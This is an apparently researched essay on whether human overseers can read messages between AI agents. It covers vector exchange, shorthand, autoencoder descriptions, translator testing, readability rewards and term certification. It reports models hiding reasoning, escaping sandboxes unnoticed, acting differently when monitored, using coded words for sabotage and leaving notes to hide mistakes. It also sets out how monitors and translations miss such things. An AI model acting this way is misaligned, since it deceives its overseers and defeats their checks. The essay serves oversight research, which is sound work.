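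| Models | Copies of one model, or different models | Versions of one model, or Qwen to Llama | Copies of one model |

Ramesh and Li first tested whether a vector could deliver a fact that the receiver lacked. One copy of a Llama model read "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and another had to say which country Alice was in. In a second game, the sender read tips about three companies and the receiver chose one to invest in. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

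| What the receiver got | Countries | Investment tips |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 2% | 54.3% |
| A text message written by the sender | 77% | 85.7% |
| One vector | 83% | 95.7% |
| The sender's whole prompt | 86% | 100% |

The vector worked better than the sender's own message. Ramesh and Li use the last row as a ceiling, but it also amounts to a text message, since the sender could have forwarded its prompt. For facts this short, copying a sentence would have worked better than either the vector or the sender's own message.

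Ramesh and Li gave two different Llama models the same questions from general benchmarks, and compared passing a vector from one model to the other with having them debate in text. Their headline gain of 27.0% is a rise from 37 to 47 correct answers on 100 logic questions. Debate scored higher on school mathematics, with 75% against 64%. Vectors did better in 48 of the 57 subjects of a larger test, and needed less than a quarter of the computing that debate did.

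Vectors also worked between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without a trained mapping, though Gemma wrote less accurate biographies with a vector from Qwen (73%) than on its own (83%). Both models had the question in these tests, so the results don't show that a vector can carry a new fact from one model family to another. The two games that required passing a new fact used identical models.

Du and colleagues tested longer messages in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. One agent made a plan, and another had 20 steps to carry out the task. The table shows how often the second agent succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

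| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from the planner | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| The plan as text in place of the vectors | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| A model trained on complete written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% |
| Vectors from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |

The receiver did no better with vectors from the wrong task than with no message, so it was evidently using the vectors' content. But on new tasks, the receiver with the right vectors beat the model trained on written plans by only half a point. That model scored higher on a mathematics benchmark, 38.4% to 36.9%, although the receiver with vectors did slightly better on the hardest problems.

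Du and colleagues also report that cutting the message to eight vectors made it about 24 times faster to produce, reducing the time from 9.19 seconds to 0.39. However, the success rate on new tasks fell to 57.5%, which is worse than with no message. Training a model to put more information into the eight vectors raised the rate to 60.5%, still slightly below the rate with no message. On familiar tasks, the trained version kept about half the benefit of the full-length message.

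LatentMAS goes furthest in removing text. In one version, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes anything. Each of the other three feeds its last vector back to itself as input, usually for 40 to 80 steps, using a fixed calculation to make the vector resemble an ordinary token's input. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent.

Across nine benchmarks, teams that exchanged vectors were on average 2.8% more accurate than text teams with the same four roles. In a version where specialists reported to a summarizer, the average gain over text was 4.6%. The vector teams also ran about four times as fast and wrote 71–84% fewer tokens. The 14.6% gain in the paper's abstract is over a single model.

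The speed advantage depends partly on how much the text teams wrote. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the four-agent text team running on Qwen3-8B averaged 38,596 tokens, three times as many as one model working alone. A terser team might have closed some of the speed gap. LatentMAS raised accuracy on that exam from 53.3% to 56.7%, or one more problem out of 30.

Zou and colleagues call the transfer "lossless" and prove that passing the cache gives the same result as making the receiver process the sender's outputs again. The transfer saves this repeated work, but the receiver may still leave much of the cache unused.

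### Why models from different companies still need text

All three designs need access to the internal vectors of both models. Du and colleagues, like Ramesh and Li, acknowledge that their methods don't work with models available only through a company's text interface. Two companies could agree to exchange vectors, but Liu warns that vectors can leak private information and that a corrupted message can affect the receiver without leaving a readable trace.

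Models differ in the length of their vectors and in how they encode information, so access alone isn't enough to exchange vectors. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies systems that handle these differences with trained links between models. Such links can be essential even between versions of the same model. When Du and colleagues removed their adapter from such a pair, success on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 4.1%.

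If every adapter works in one direction between one pair of models, connecting ten models to one another takes 10 × 9 = 90 adapters. A shared format would need only 20, one into it and one out of it for each model. Liu lists a reusable shared format as an open problem. Models that exchange text already have a shared format in English, which a new model can use without an adapter.

KV caches are also large. A model with 36 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token at each layer, with two bytes per number, needs about 147 kilobytes for every token. A cache for 1,000 tokens is then 147 megabytes, while the text itself is about 4 kilobytes. Liu gives the condition for a transfer to save time:

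time saved > setup time + message size / transfer speed + time to align and insert the message

At 125 megabytes per second, a common speed for an office network, the cache would take 1.2 seconds to arrive. Inside one machine it would take a small fraction of that. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) describes compressing the cache before passing it on, to reduce the amount of data sent. Latent communication is easiest between copies of one model on the same hardware, and many systems that a single company runs are set up this way.

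### Translating vectors by the beliefs they produce

In 2017, Andreas, Dragan and Klein tried to interpret the vectors sent by the simulated cars, which they called "neuralese". They had no bilingual speakers and no examples of the same message in both languages. But they could calculate what each message should lead a listener to believe, so they translated each vector into the human phrase that produced the most similar belief.

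Take a car that may be approaching an intersection, inside it or past it. These invented numbers show the probabilities that a listener would assign after each message:

| Message | Approaching | Inside | Past |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "going in" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| "ok" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The method measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two beliefs are identical:

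mismatch = Σ P(state | vector) × log₂ [P(state | vector) / P(state | phrase)]

The mismatch is 0.05 bits for "going in" and 0.66 for "ok", so the method picks "going in". A conventional translator might pick "ok" just because players often say it in that situation. The full method averages the mismatch over the situations where the vector is likely to occur.

Andreas and colleagues considered choosing the phrase that makes the listener act correctly, but found that this phrase could be false. In their example, a listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" for one of three shapes, and its language has words only for "few sides" and "many sides". The target is a large hexagon. The listener is sure to pull the right lever if told "few", which is false, but might pull the wrong one if told "many", which is true but also fits a small shape. An overseer needs the true description, even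 if another phrase would produce better results.

They also proved that a rational listener can't lose much reward from matching beliefs. In a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, an average mismatch of D, measured in natural-log units, lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D). A mismatch of 0.02 therefore lowers it by at most 0.2.

The method worked well for naming colours but poorly in the driving game. There, a simulated human listener had to decide which of two situations a translated message came from. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for messages that people had written. The method also needs records of people doing the same task, and can translate messages only into phrases those people used. Ramesh and Li suggest that a similar approach could help interpret language models' vectors.

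### Turning activations into English

A natural language autoencoder writes its own description of a vector instead of choosing one from a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of a model together. One, the verbalizer, reads a vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards a close match:

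score = 1 − error of the rebuilt vector / error of always guessing the average vector

Both errors are average squared distances, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Editing the description can change what the model does, which is evidence that the description captures something real. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description and used the reconstructor to turn that change into a vector. When they added the vector to the model's state, the rhyme changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

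Descriptions have also helped researchers find faults. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

The descriptions often include false details. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They found little sign that the two models were hiding information in the wording, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered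 the score.

### How far to trust the descriptions

A description can identify the right vector without being true, just as "the neighbour with the stolen car" may identify the right neighbour even if nobody stole the car. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstructing a vector from its description tests only whether the description identifies the vector.

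Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a person will read a description correctly. If a verbalizer wrote "trademark" whenever it should write "copyright", and the reverse, and its reconstructor swapped the words back, the rebuilt vectors would be just as good, but the descriptions would mislead readers. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which an autoencoder that started out writing implausible descriptions ended with a reconstruction score of 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard one. Judges found a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

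Denamganaï then tested what monitors could learn from the descriptions, using about 95 conversations for each of two open models. Each monitor had to rank one true account of a conversation above eight false ones. Monitors can sometimes identify the true account without the descriptions, so Denamganaï corrected the scores much as Cao and colleagues corrected for guessing. A corrected score, or gain, of 0% means that a monitor did no better than with unrelated evidence, and 100% means a perfect ranking.

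When the false accounts described other conversations, monitors for the Qwen model gained 58–74%. In the harder test, each false account was the true one with one or two claims changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A language model reading the descriptions then gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same monitor gained 92–100% when it read the conversation itself.

A secret code between the verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't explain the poor result. A reconstructor from a different model family, which could not have shared such a code, did as well with Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's own reconstructor had some advantage with Gemma's descriptions but still could not reliably identify the true account.

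Conversations are an easy subject because a monitor can read them directly. Denamganaï also tested whether monitors could tell when a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the conversation doesn't reveal. Running the model again without the hint showed whether the answer had changed. A simple classifier could detect the hint's effect in the vector, but the descriptions never mentioned it, and monitors that read them recovered little of this information.

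These studies examined vectors from models processing ordinary text, and messages between agents would probably be harder to read. The autoencoders were built for one layer of one model, while LatentMAS passes keys and values from every layer. There is some evidence that a verbalizer can still work on a modified model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to 12 models that had been further trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the descriptions named the word at 14–27% of positions. But the monitor that nearly always found the true account in Denamganaï's test relied on a transcript, which agents that pass vectors don't leave.

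## Whether another model can translate for human overseers

Overseers who can't read agents' messages could ask another model to put them into plain English. Models already do much of the reading. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes it as typical to have one highly capable agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the text it uses to plan them. The optimistic argument for relying on translation goes like this:

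1. Models can recover the content of shorthand that people can't read.
2. A model that can recover the content can also write it out in ordinary prose.
3. Overseers can give this job to a model they trust.
4. Anyone who reads the translation learns what they would have learned if the agents had written in prose.
5. Shorthand therefore costs overseers some convenience, but no oversight.

### What a monitor misses

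Step 1 is largely true of BabelTele, but models kept from 74% to 99.5% of their accuracy, depending on which model wrote the shorthand and which one read it. An overseer may not be able to choose which model writes. The writer also chose its abbreviations for the agent that has to act on the message, not for the monitor.

Step 3 makes this worse, because people often have more reason to trust a weaker model. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen model answered 79% of questions correctly from the original passages and 64% from Gemini's shorthand. Gemini itself scored 97% and 88%, so shorthand widened the gap between the two models from 18 points to 24. A model's size did not reliably predict how well it read shorthand, so overseers would have to test each monitor on the model it would watch.

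A stronger monitor would probably miss less, but it may be harder to trust. If it is a copy of the agents' own model, it may also have the same blind spots. Zhu and colleagues warn that converting text to BabelTele can change its effects in unexpected ways, which could compromise safety in critical uses.

Translating a text is harder than answering questions about it, but step 2 assumes that a model that can answer the questions can also translate. A reader with a multiple-choice question knows what to look for and has four answers to choose from, while a translator has to work out the meaning of every symbol, including those nobody would think to ask about.

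Full translations are also expensive. Take the 5,000-token passage that shrinks to 1,395 tokens, and suppose that output costs twice as much as input. If an agent writes directly in shorthand and one other agent reads it, they save 3,605 tokens of output and 3,605 of input. The translator has to read the shorthand and write out the full prose. In units of one input token:

Saved by the agents: 3,605 × 2 + 3,605 = 10,815
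Cost of the translation: 1,395 + 5,000 × 2 = 11,395

Translating every message would take more compute than the shorthand saved, unless the translator needed less compute than the agents or more than one agent read each message. Overseers would probably have a monitor read the shorthand directly and translate only the messages it flagged. People would then not see any problem the monitor missed.

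### Four kinds of message

The argument also assumes that the message contains everything the translator needs, which is true of only one form of unreadable communication.

| Kind of message | What a translator needs | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand that a model can read cold | The message | Small details go missing, or the translator guesses them |
| A code that depends on shared history | Earlier rounds, and what both agents could see | A plausible instruction that nobody gave |
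| Plain words with private meanings | A record of how the agents use the words | The words come back unchanged |
| Vectors | Access to the model's internals and a trained decoder | A fluent description with false details |

Private meanings are hard to translate because the translating model may not detect them. If agents call a colourless object "red", a model asked to put their messages into plain English will probably leave "red" unchanged.

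An ordinary translator can't translate vectors. Natural language autoencoders can describe them, but monitors that relied on the descriptions often couldn't tell a true account from one with a single claim changed. Redwood Research (2026) warns that letting agents communicate through internal vectors could rapidly make them much harder to monitor.

One message can mix several of these forms. Suppose an agent writes `bkup after cold read → 4`. Most models could expand "bkup" to "backup". "Cold read" might be the agents' own name for an independent check, and "4" might refer to a valve test they agreed on earlier. Without this context, a translator could write "Make a backup after the cold read, then go to step 4", and an overseer would have no reason to suspect that step 4 doesn't exist.

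### Translations that are fluent and wrong

Even shorthand that needs no history can have two reasonable translations. Suppose an agent reports:

`bkup srv restart✗ ∵ disk chk 12 err; await Mia OK ⇒ cp 40 new`

- What the agent meant: "I have not restarted the backup server, because the disk check found 12 errors. Once Mia approves, I will copy the 40 newest files."
- A possible translation: "The backup server failed to restart because the disk check found 12 errors. Once Mia approves, I will copy 40 new files."

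The ✗ could mean that the agent left the server alone or that somebody tried to restart it. The translator had to choose one meaning, and a reader who sees only the finished sentence can't tell that there was a choice, whereas a reader of the original shorthand can at least see that it is unclear.

No translator can get around missing information. If it works only from the message, then

I(content; translation) ≤ I(content; message)

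Here *I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. A translator can only guess at missing details, and its guesses are least reliable when agents do something unusual.

Asking a second model for its own translation helps less than it seems to. Suppose that each of two models misreads ✗ in 10% of messages, and that there is only one plausible wrong reading. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

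Independent mistakes: wrong when they agree = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) ≈ 1.2%
Identical mistakes: wrong when they agree = 10%

If two models make identical mistakes when translating a message, their translations always agree and the second adds nothing. Real models probably share some mistakes but not all. The shared training that helps them read each other's shorthand also gives them similar expectations about what an unclear message means.

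Disagreement between two translating models is more useful than agreement because it shows an overseer which symbol to ask about. For example, one model might write "failed to restart" where the other writes "not restarted". Overseers could also tell a translator to mark its guesses, much as Shannon marked missing letters with dashes, but it could mark only the guesses it detected.

### Testing a translator with held-out questions

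Overseers can measure these mistakes before they rely on a translator:

1. A tester collects prose messages and writes questions about them, which none of the models see.
2. The agents' model rewrites the messages in shorthand.
3. The translator turns the shorthand back into prose without seeing the originals.
4. Some people answer the questions from the original messages, and others answer them from the translations. They can also answer "not stated", which separates missing information from false information.
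5. The tester compares the errors separately for negations, quantities and intentions.

For the message about the backup server, the answers might be:

| Question | From the original | From the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone try to restart the server? | No | Yes |
| How many errors did the disk check find? | 12 | 12 |
| Which files does the agent intend to copy? | The 40 newest | Not stated |
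| What is the agent waiting for? | Mia's approval | Mia's approval |

Two of the four answers changed. A full test would need many more messages. These invented results show why the tester should separate the types of question:

| Type of question | Number asked | Right from the originals | Right from the translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics and main events | 700 | 679 | 665 |
| Negations | 100 | 96 | 84 |
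| Quantities | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| Intentions | 100 | 92 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 965 | 910 |

The translations kept 910 of the 965 correct answers (94%), but wrong answers about intentions rose from 8 to 29, and wrong answers about negations rose from 4 to 16.

The tester could also have a model answer the same questions directly from the shorthand. If the model gets the negations right, the translator introduced the errors. If it gets them wrong, the compression may have removed the information, and a better translator might not help.

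Rare mistakes take a lot of testing to rule out. A translator that reverses 3 in every 100 negations would still have about a 5% chance of translating 100 of them without a mistake (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95% confidence that a translator reverses fewer than 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 negations without an error. At 1 in 1,000, a translator working through 70,000 messages with one negation each would still reverse about 70.

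Intentions are the hardest to test, because the tester has to know what the agent intended. The tester can give the agent a goal, let it write its messages, and ask readers of the translation what the goal was. This also works for agents that write in shorthand from the start, where there is no prose original to compare with the translation. The result applies only to that writer, that translator and that kind of task, so the tester would have to repeat the test whenever one of them changed.

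### Translating a code without examples

Human translators normally learn from texts that exist in both languages, but there are no such texts for a code that two agents have just invented. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to translate such codes without them. They trained pairs of small neural networks to play a game. The sender looks at a photograph and sends six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and the receiver uses them to pick the photograph out of ten.

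The photographs came from a collection of 117,000, each with five English captions. The researchers trained a translation system on general English, then on the networks' messages and the captions, without showing it which caption belonged with which message. The system learned partly by back-translation, in which it translates a text into the other language and practises recovering the original from that translation.

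BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Translations of the networks' messages had BLEU scores between 6.1 and 9.2, depending on the version of the game. Translations of messages from untrained networks scored 0.07. The same method scored 5.65 when translating Chinese captions into English, though it had far fewer captions to learn from.

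The system extracted some information from the messages, but not enough for oversight. On a separate score of how well a text matches its photograph, translations of the untrained networks' messages averaged 0.15, translations of the trained networks' messages averaged at most 0.19, and the real captions averaged 0.29. The best translations therefore closed less than a third of the gap between the translations from untrained networks and the real captions.

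Levy and colleagues found that translations usually captured the main object or theme but not all the fine details. One translation ended with "and a mouse", although the photograph showed no mouse. They suspect the system had learned to write captions of a typical length and sometimes invented details to fill the remaining space.

A translation can also get a good BLEU score while leaving out what mattered to the receiver. In one version of the game, all ten photographs showed the same kind of object, such as a giraffe. The researchers suspect that the networks told the photographs apart by features such as the angle, the background or the size of the object. A translation like "a giraffe standing in a field" would share several words with the caption, but it wouldn't help anyone pick the right photograph.

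The translator's performance on the same test photographs was also uncorrelated between runs of the game, which Levy and colleagues take as evidence that each run produced its own code. An overseer might therefore have to train a new translator for every group of agents, and a short-lived group may not send enough messages to train one. The researchers also knew that every message described a photograph, and they had English descriptions of the same photographs, which overseers may lack.

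For future work, they propose translating a message into English and back into the code, then checking whether it still works for the receiver. This would catch the giraffe problem, because the English would have to include whatever distinguished the right photograph from the others. But the English could be false if the two translations made mistakes that cancelled out. Having a person choose the photograph from the English alone would avoid this.

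### Less reasoning to translate

A translator can translate only what a model writes, and AISI reported in December 2026 that models are increasingly able to work without writing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected when it published a warning in May.

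The Chinese news site Ifeng summarised the findings in *Has AI Learned Mental Arithmetic and How to Dodge Monitors?* (2026). Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested had solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimated roughly 15 to 40 minutes on a broader set of tasks. Its authors had previously predicted that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

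Recent models were also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. Recent models more often escaped from weak simulated sandboxes, which are meant to restrict what an agent can do, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

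Some models changed their behaviour when they thought they were being watched, and translation would not protect against this. OpenAI found, for example, that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor.

Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the whole decline. The Stack (2026) quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, which reports that the model was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Astra's text was therefore generally less informative to monitors even when the two models wrote about the same amount. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, called the trend deeply worrying and wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

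AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. It saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself. Wang and colleagues found that better pretraining is associated with better unwritten reasoning, which also suggests that the decline won't reverse by itself.

### Readable reasoning that leaves out the cause

The main objection to treating readability as safety is that readable text may not show what drove the behaviour. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer or action. The solution to the seating problem was easy to read but misrepresented how the model had reached 1,440.

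An agent that deletes a log to hide its own mistake might write "Removing old files to free up space." Anyone can read that sentence, and the deletion may really free up space. Even if another model translated it accurately, the overseer would not know why the agent deleted the log. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

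*Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) replies that reasoning doesn't need to be completely faithful to be useful. It argues that, for most practical purposes, a monitor only needs to identify particular things about a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. In its tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions. The agent in the example might give a false reason for deleting the log but still write down the file's name and a plan to delete it before the next audit, which could be enough for a monitor to catch the agent.

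The case is stronger for tasks that a model can't do without writing. Korbak and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying itself out of a company's servers unnoticed, would probably take complex planning, which needs working memory to hold intermediate results. In a standard language model, any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the written text. A model could leave its motive out of the text, but it would have to write down the results it needed later.

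This argument supports monitoring, but it doesn't guarantee that people can read what the model writes. A model can also record intermediate results in shorthand, so an overseer might still need a translator for the steps the model had to write down. The argument also covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing. A model may no longer need to write out a plan that it once had to work through in text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed and may be fragile, and they recommend using it alongside other safety methods.

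Messages between agents also need to be informative because an agent can't act on information it doesn't have, however much the sender can work out internally. An agent that wants another to restart server 7 at two in the morning has to tell it which server and when. A monitor that can read the message will learn what the agents are about to do, even if neither wrote down any reasoning.

A message between agents doesn't have to include its purpose. "Restart server 7 at 02:00" could serve maintenance or sabotage, and an overseer would need other evidence to tell which, such as the maintenance schedule or what the agents did next. If the translator changed the 7 to a 1, the overseer would check the wrong server.

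## What would keep messages between models readable

People would need fewer translators if agents kept writing to each other in language people can follow. Whether agents do will depend partly on the cost and partly on the rules developers and governments set.

### Pressures for and against human language

Shorter messages are cheaper, but the saving can be small. Suppose a company's 1,000 agents each send 100 messages a day, and each message is 200 tokens long and goes to ten other agents. The agents write 20 million tokens a day and read 200 million. At DeepSeek's listed prices for V4-Pro, this costs about $104 a day. Shorthand half as long would save $52, which might pay for an hour of an engineer's time. If engineers then had to spend an extra hour a day working out why tasks had failed, the company would gain nothing. With a model that costs ten times as much, the saving would be $520,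 and the extra hour might be worth it.

Speed may matter more than cost. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, agents that exchanged vectors finished about four times as fast as agents that wrote to each other. A company defending its network against an attack may care more about responding quickly than about using fewer tokens.

Training on outcomes alone also pushes agents away from ordinary language, because an unreadable message that works earns the same reward as a readable one. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from a single model's reasoning, in which OpenAI's o3 consistently used words like "fudge" to mean "sabotage". The paper argues that messages between models face the same pressure.

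In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that because models compute with high-dimensional vectors, turning those vectors into sentences loses information and lets agents' behaviour drift. They also argue that training a model to predict text doesn't teach it to keep to a role, recognise where its task ends or keep track of which agents depend on it. They suggest considering models built from the start for structured communication, though they accept that natural language helps people oversee agents.

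The problems with roles and tasks don't require agents to give up text. A message with labelled fields could record the same things in a form that people can read:

`from: tester | task: valve 4 | done when: pressure reported | waiting on this: Tuesday restart`

Models seem to lose only a modest amount of information so far by exchanging text, since Zou and colleagues' teams that exchanged vectors were just 2.8% more accurate on average than their teams that exchanged text.

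Several pressures favour human language. Models learn from human text, so even models from different companies can already exchange messages in English, while a new model would have to learn a private code. Engineers can search English logs when something breaks. If a person has to approve a step, at least one message has to be readable.

These pressures are strongest where messages pass between companies or reach a person, so those messages will probably stay in text. They are weakest among copies of one model working together in one company's data centre. Vectors are easiest to exchange there, and outsiders are least able to see whether agents are exchanging them.

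### Rewarding readable wording

Developers could reward agents for readable messages, much as DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language. In its simplest form:

reward = share of tasks completed + w × readability

Here w is the weight that the developer gives to readability. Suppose agents that write prose complete 90% of their tasks and score 0.9 for readability, while agents that write shorthand complete 92% and score 0.3. Prose earns the higher reward if

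0.90 + 0.9w > 0.92 + 0.3w

so w has to be more than about 0.03. If shorthand raised the success rate to 98%, w would have to be more than 0.13. The better an unreadable style works, the more performance a developer has to be willing to give up.

The main difficulty is measuring readability. A formula or a list of permitted words would miss agents that misuse ordinary words, such as by calling a colourless object "red". A better test would be to give the message to a reader who hasn't seen the earlier conversation and ask questions about it. Training would then need a reader for every message. A strong model would be the wrong choice because it can follow shorthand that people can't. A developer could use a weaker model for most messages and have people check a sample.

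Agents can also develop a private code after training, so a developer would have to test teams that have worked together for a long time as well as new ones.

### Keeping people in the conversation

Facebook's researchers kept their negotiating bots close to human language by training them against a fixed model that imitated people. Another option is to have models communicate with real people. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects an artificial language. They had 30 people play a naming game with each other and 15 play it with Llama 3 70B, and told all 45 that their partner was human. They compared the results with earlier simulations in which the model played with itself.

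The game had 27 items that differed in shape, colour and number, with three options for each. Players first learned meaningless labels, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", for 15 of them. They then took turns over four rounds naming an item for their partner, who had to pick it out of four. They could change the labels during play, and the model's list was updated with each new label it produced.

Players in every kind of pair came to understand each other reliably. When the model played with itself, its labels were less varied and more often covered several items. Pairs made up of a person and a model developed languages more like those of human pairs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model adapted to people's stronger preferences.

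Labels that cover several items make messages ambiguous even to a monitor who knows the language. Human participation might reduce this ambiguity.

But a language can have a human-like structure and still mean nothing to an outsider, as "pikuku" does. Including a person ensures only that somebody has had a chance to learn it. Each mixed pair included one person, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence one person would have among 1,000 agents. Agents might use one style with the person and another among themselves.

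Human participation is also slow. Each session took about 70 minutes and included 120 rounds of naming and guessing. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to read the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face message board. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose including human interaction in training, so that a person wouldn't have to join every later conversation. But nobody has shown that the effect would last after people stopped taking part.

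### Glossaries and plain-language logs

Developers could let agents invent terms as long as they define each one in plain English:

`cold hands: reviewers who have no stake in the result`

A glossary of 200 terms at 25 tokens each is 5,000 tokens long, and having 1,000 agents each read it once costs about $2 in total at DeepSeek's prices. Keeping the definitions accurate is harder. Agents may start using a term differently without changing its entry, and they may not define a word like "red" at all because they don't treat it as new. Somebody would still have to compare the entries with how agents use the words.

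Agents could also write to each other in shorthand and put a plain-English version of each message in a log. Suppose the plain-English version is 200 tokens long, the shorthand is 60, and an output token costs twice as much as an input token. The table gives the cost of one message as a multiple of the price of one input token, excluding the cost of people reading the log.

| | Prose only | Shorthand with a prose log |
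|---|---|---|
| One agent reads it | 600 | 580 |
| Ten agents read it | 2,400 | 1,120 |

With one reader, the log uses up nearly all of the saving. With ten, the agents still save more than half.

The weakness of a log is that the receiving agent doesn't act on it. The sender may leave something out of the English version, by mistake or on purpose. Scribner mentions a related case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which some models left instructions for their future selves to hide mistakes from users. An agent that does this might also write a misleading log.

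A developer could test the log by sometimes giving the receiver the English version in place of the shorthand. If the receiver then does something different, the two versions probably don't have the same content. The test needs repeated trials, because agents don't always respond the same way to the same message. It can't detect a private meaning if the same word, such as "red", appears in both versions.

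### Certifying shared terms

Agents can misunderstand each other even in plain English. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of one agent telling another to "flag high-risk cases". If the first agent uses "high-risk" for any case that raises a concern and the second uses it only for severe ones, the system will miss threats while both agents follow what they take to be the same policy. This can happen between copies of one model if developers fine-tune them differently, give them different instructions or update them separately.

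The researchers, most of them at Microsoft AI, published a way to test for this in February 2026:

1. A tester chooses a term, such as "harmful", and a sample of events that both agents can examine, such as social media posts. Each event has a public identifier.
2. Each agent decides whether the term applies to each event. It can answer yes, no or neutral.
3. A program records every answer in a public ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed.
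4. The program takes the events where both agents answered yes or no and counts how often they contradicted each other.
5. It calculates an upper limit on the true rate of contradiction, to allow for the small sample.
6. The term joins the certified vocabulary if this limit is no higher than a chosen threshold and both agents gave definite answers often enough.
7. The agents use only certified terms for decisions on which they need to agree. They can still use other words when less is at stake.

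The upper limit in the fifth step comes from a standard statistical formula. If k is the number of comparisons and p is the share that were contradictions, then

limit = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

For 95% confidence, z is about 1.645. With 100 comparisons, the limit is 2.6% for no contradictions, 4.4% for one and 5.9% for two, so with a threshold of 5%, a term fails if the agents contradict each other twice. A term with no contradictions needs at least 52 comparisons to pass, so rarely used terms can fail because the sample includes too few events to which they apply.

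Meanings can change after certification, so the tester repeats the audit on fresh events and removes any term that now fails. The agents can try to restore a removed term by renegotiating its meaning. The agent that has given fewer definite answers adopts the other's meaning, and the tester audits the term again.

### What the certification tests found

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with six colour words. They used a threshold of 5% and added random errors to the agents' answers. The table shows how often the agents contradicted each other.

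| How the agents differed | With all six terms | With certified terms only | Average number certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different meanings for some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Randomly different meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The headline reduction of 72–96% comes from the last two rows. Random errors alone would make two identical agents contradict each other about 2% of the time, so certification removed nearly all the disagreement it could.

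But the 96% is much less useful because 95 of 100 runs certified no terms when the agents' meanings differed randomly. The 1.8% can only apply to the few runs in which some terms passed. Schoenegger and colleagues reasonably treat an empty vocabulary as a correct warning that the agents can't rely on each other's words, but it doesn't give the agents any way to communicate.

They also changed the meaning of a term partway through some simulations. Disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6% when nobody repeated the audit. Repeating the audit brought disagreement back to about 2%, but reduced the certified vocabulary from an average of 4.4 terms to 3.5. Renegotiation raised that average to 4.0.

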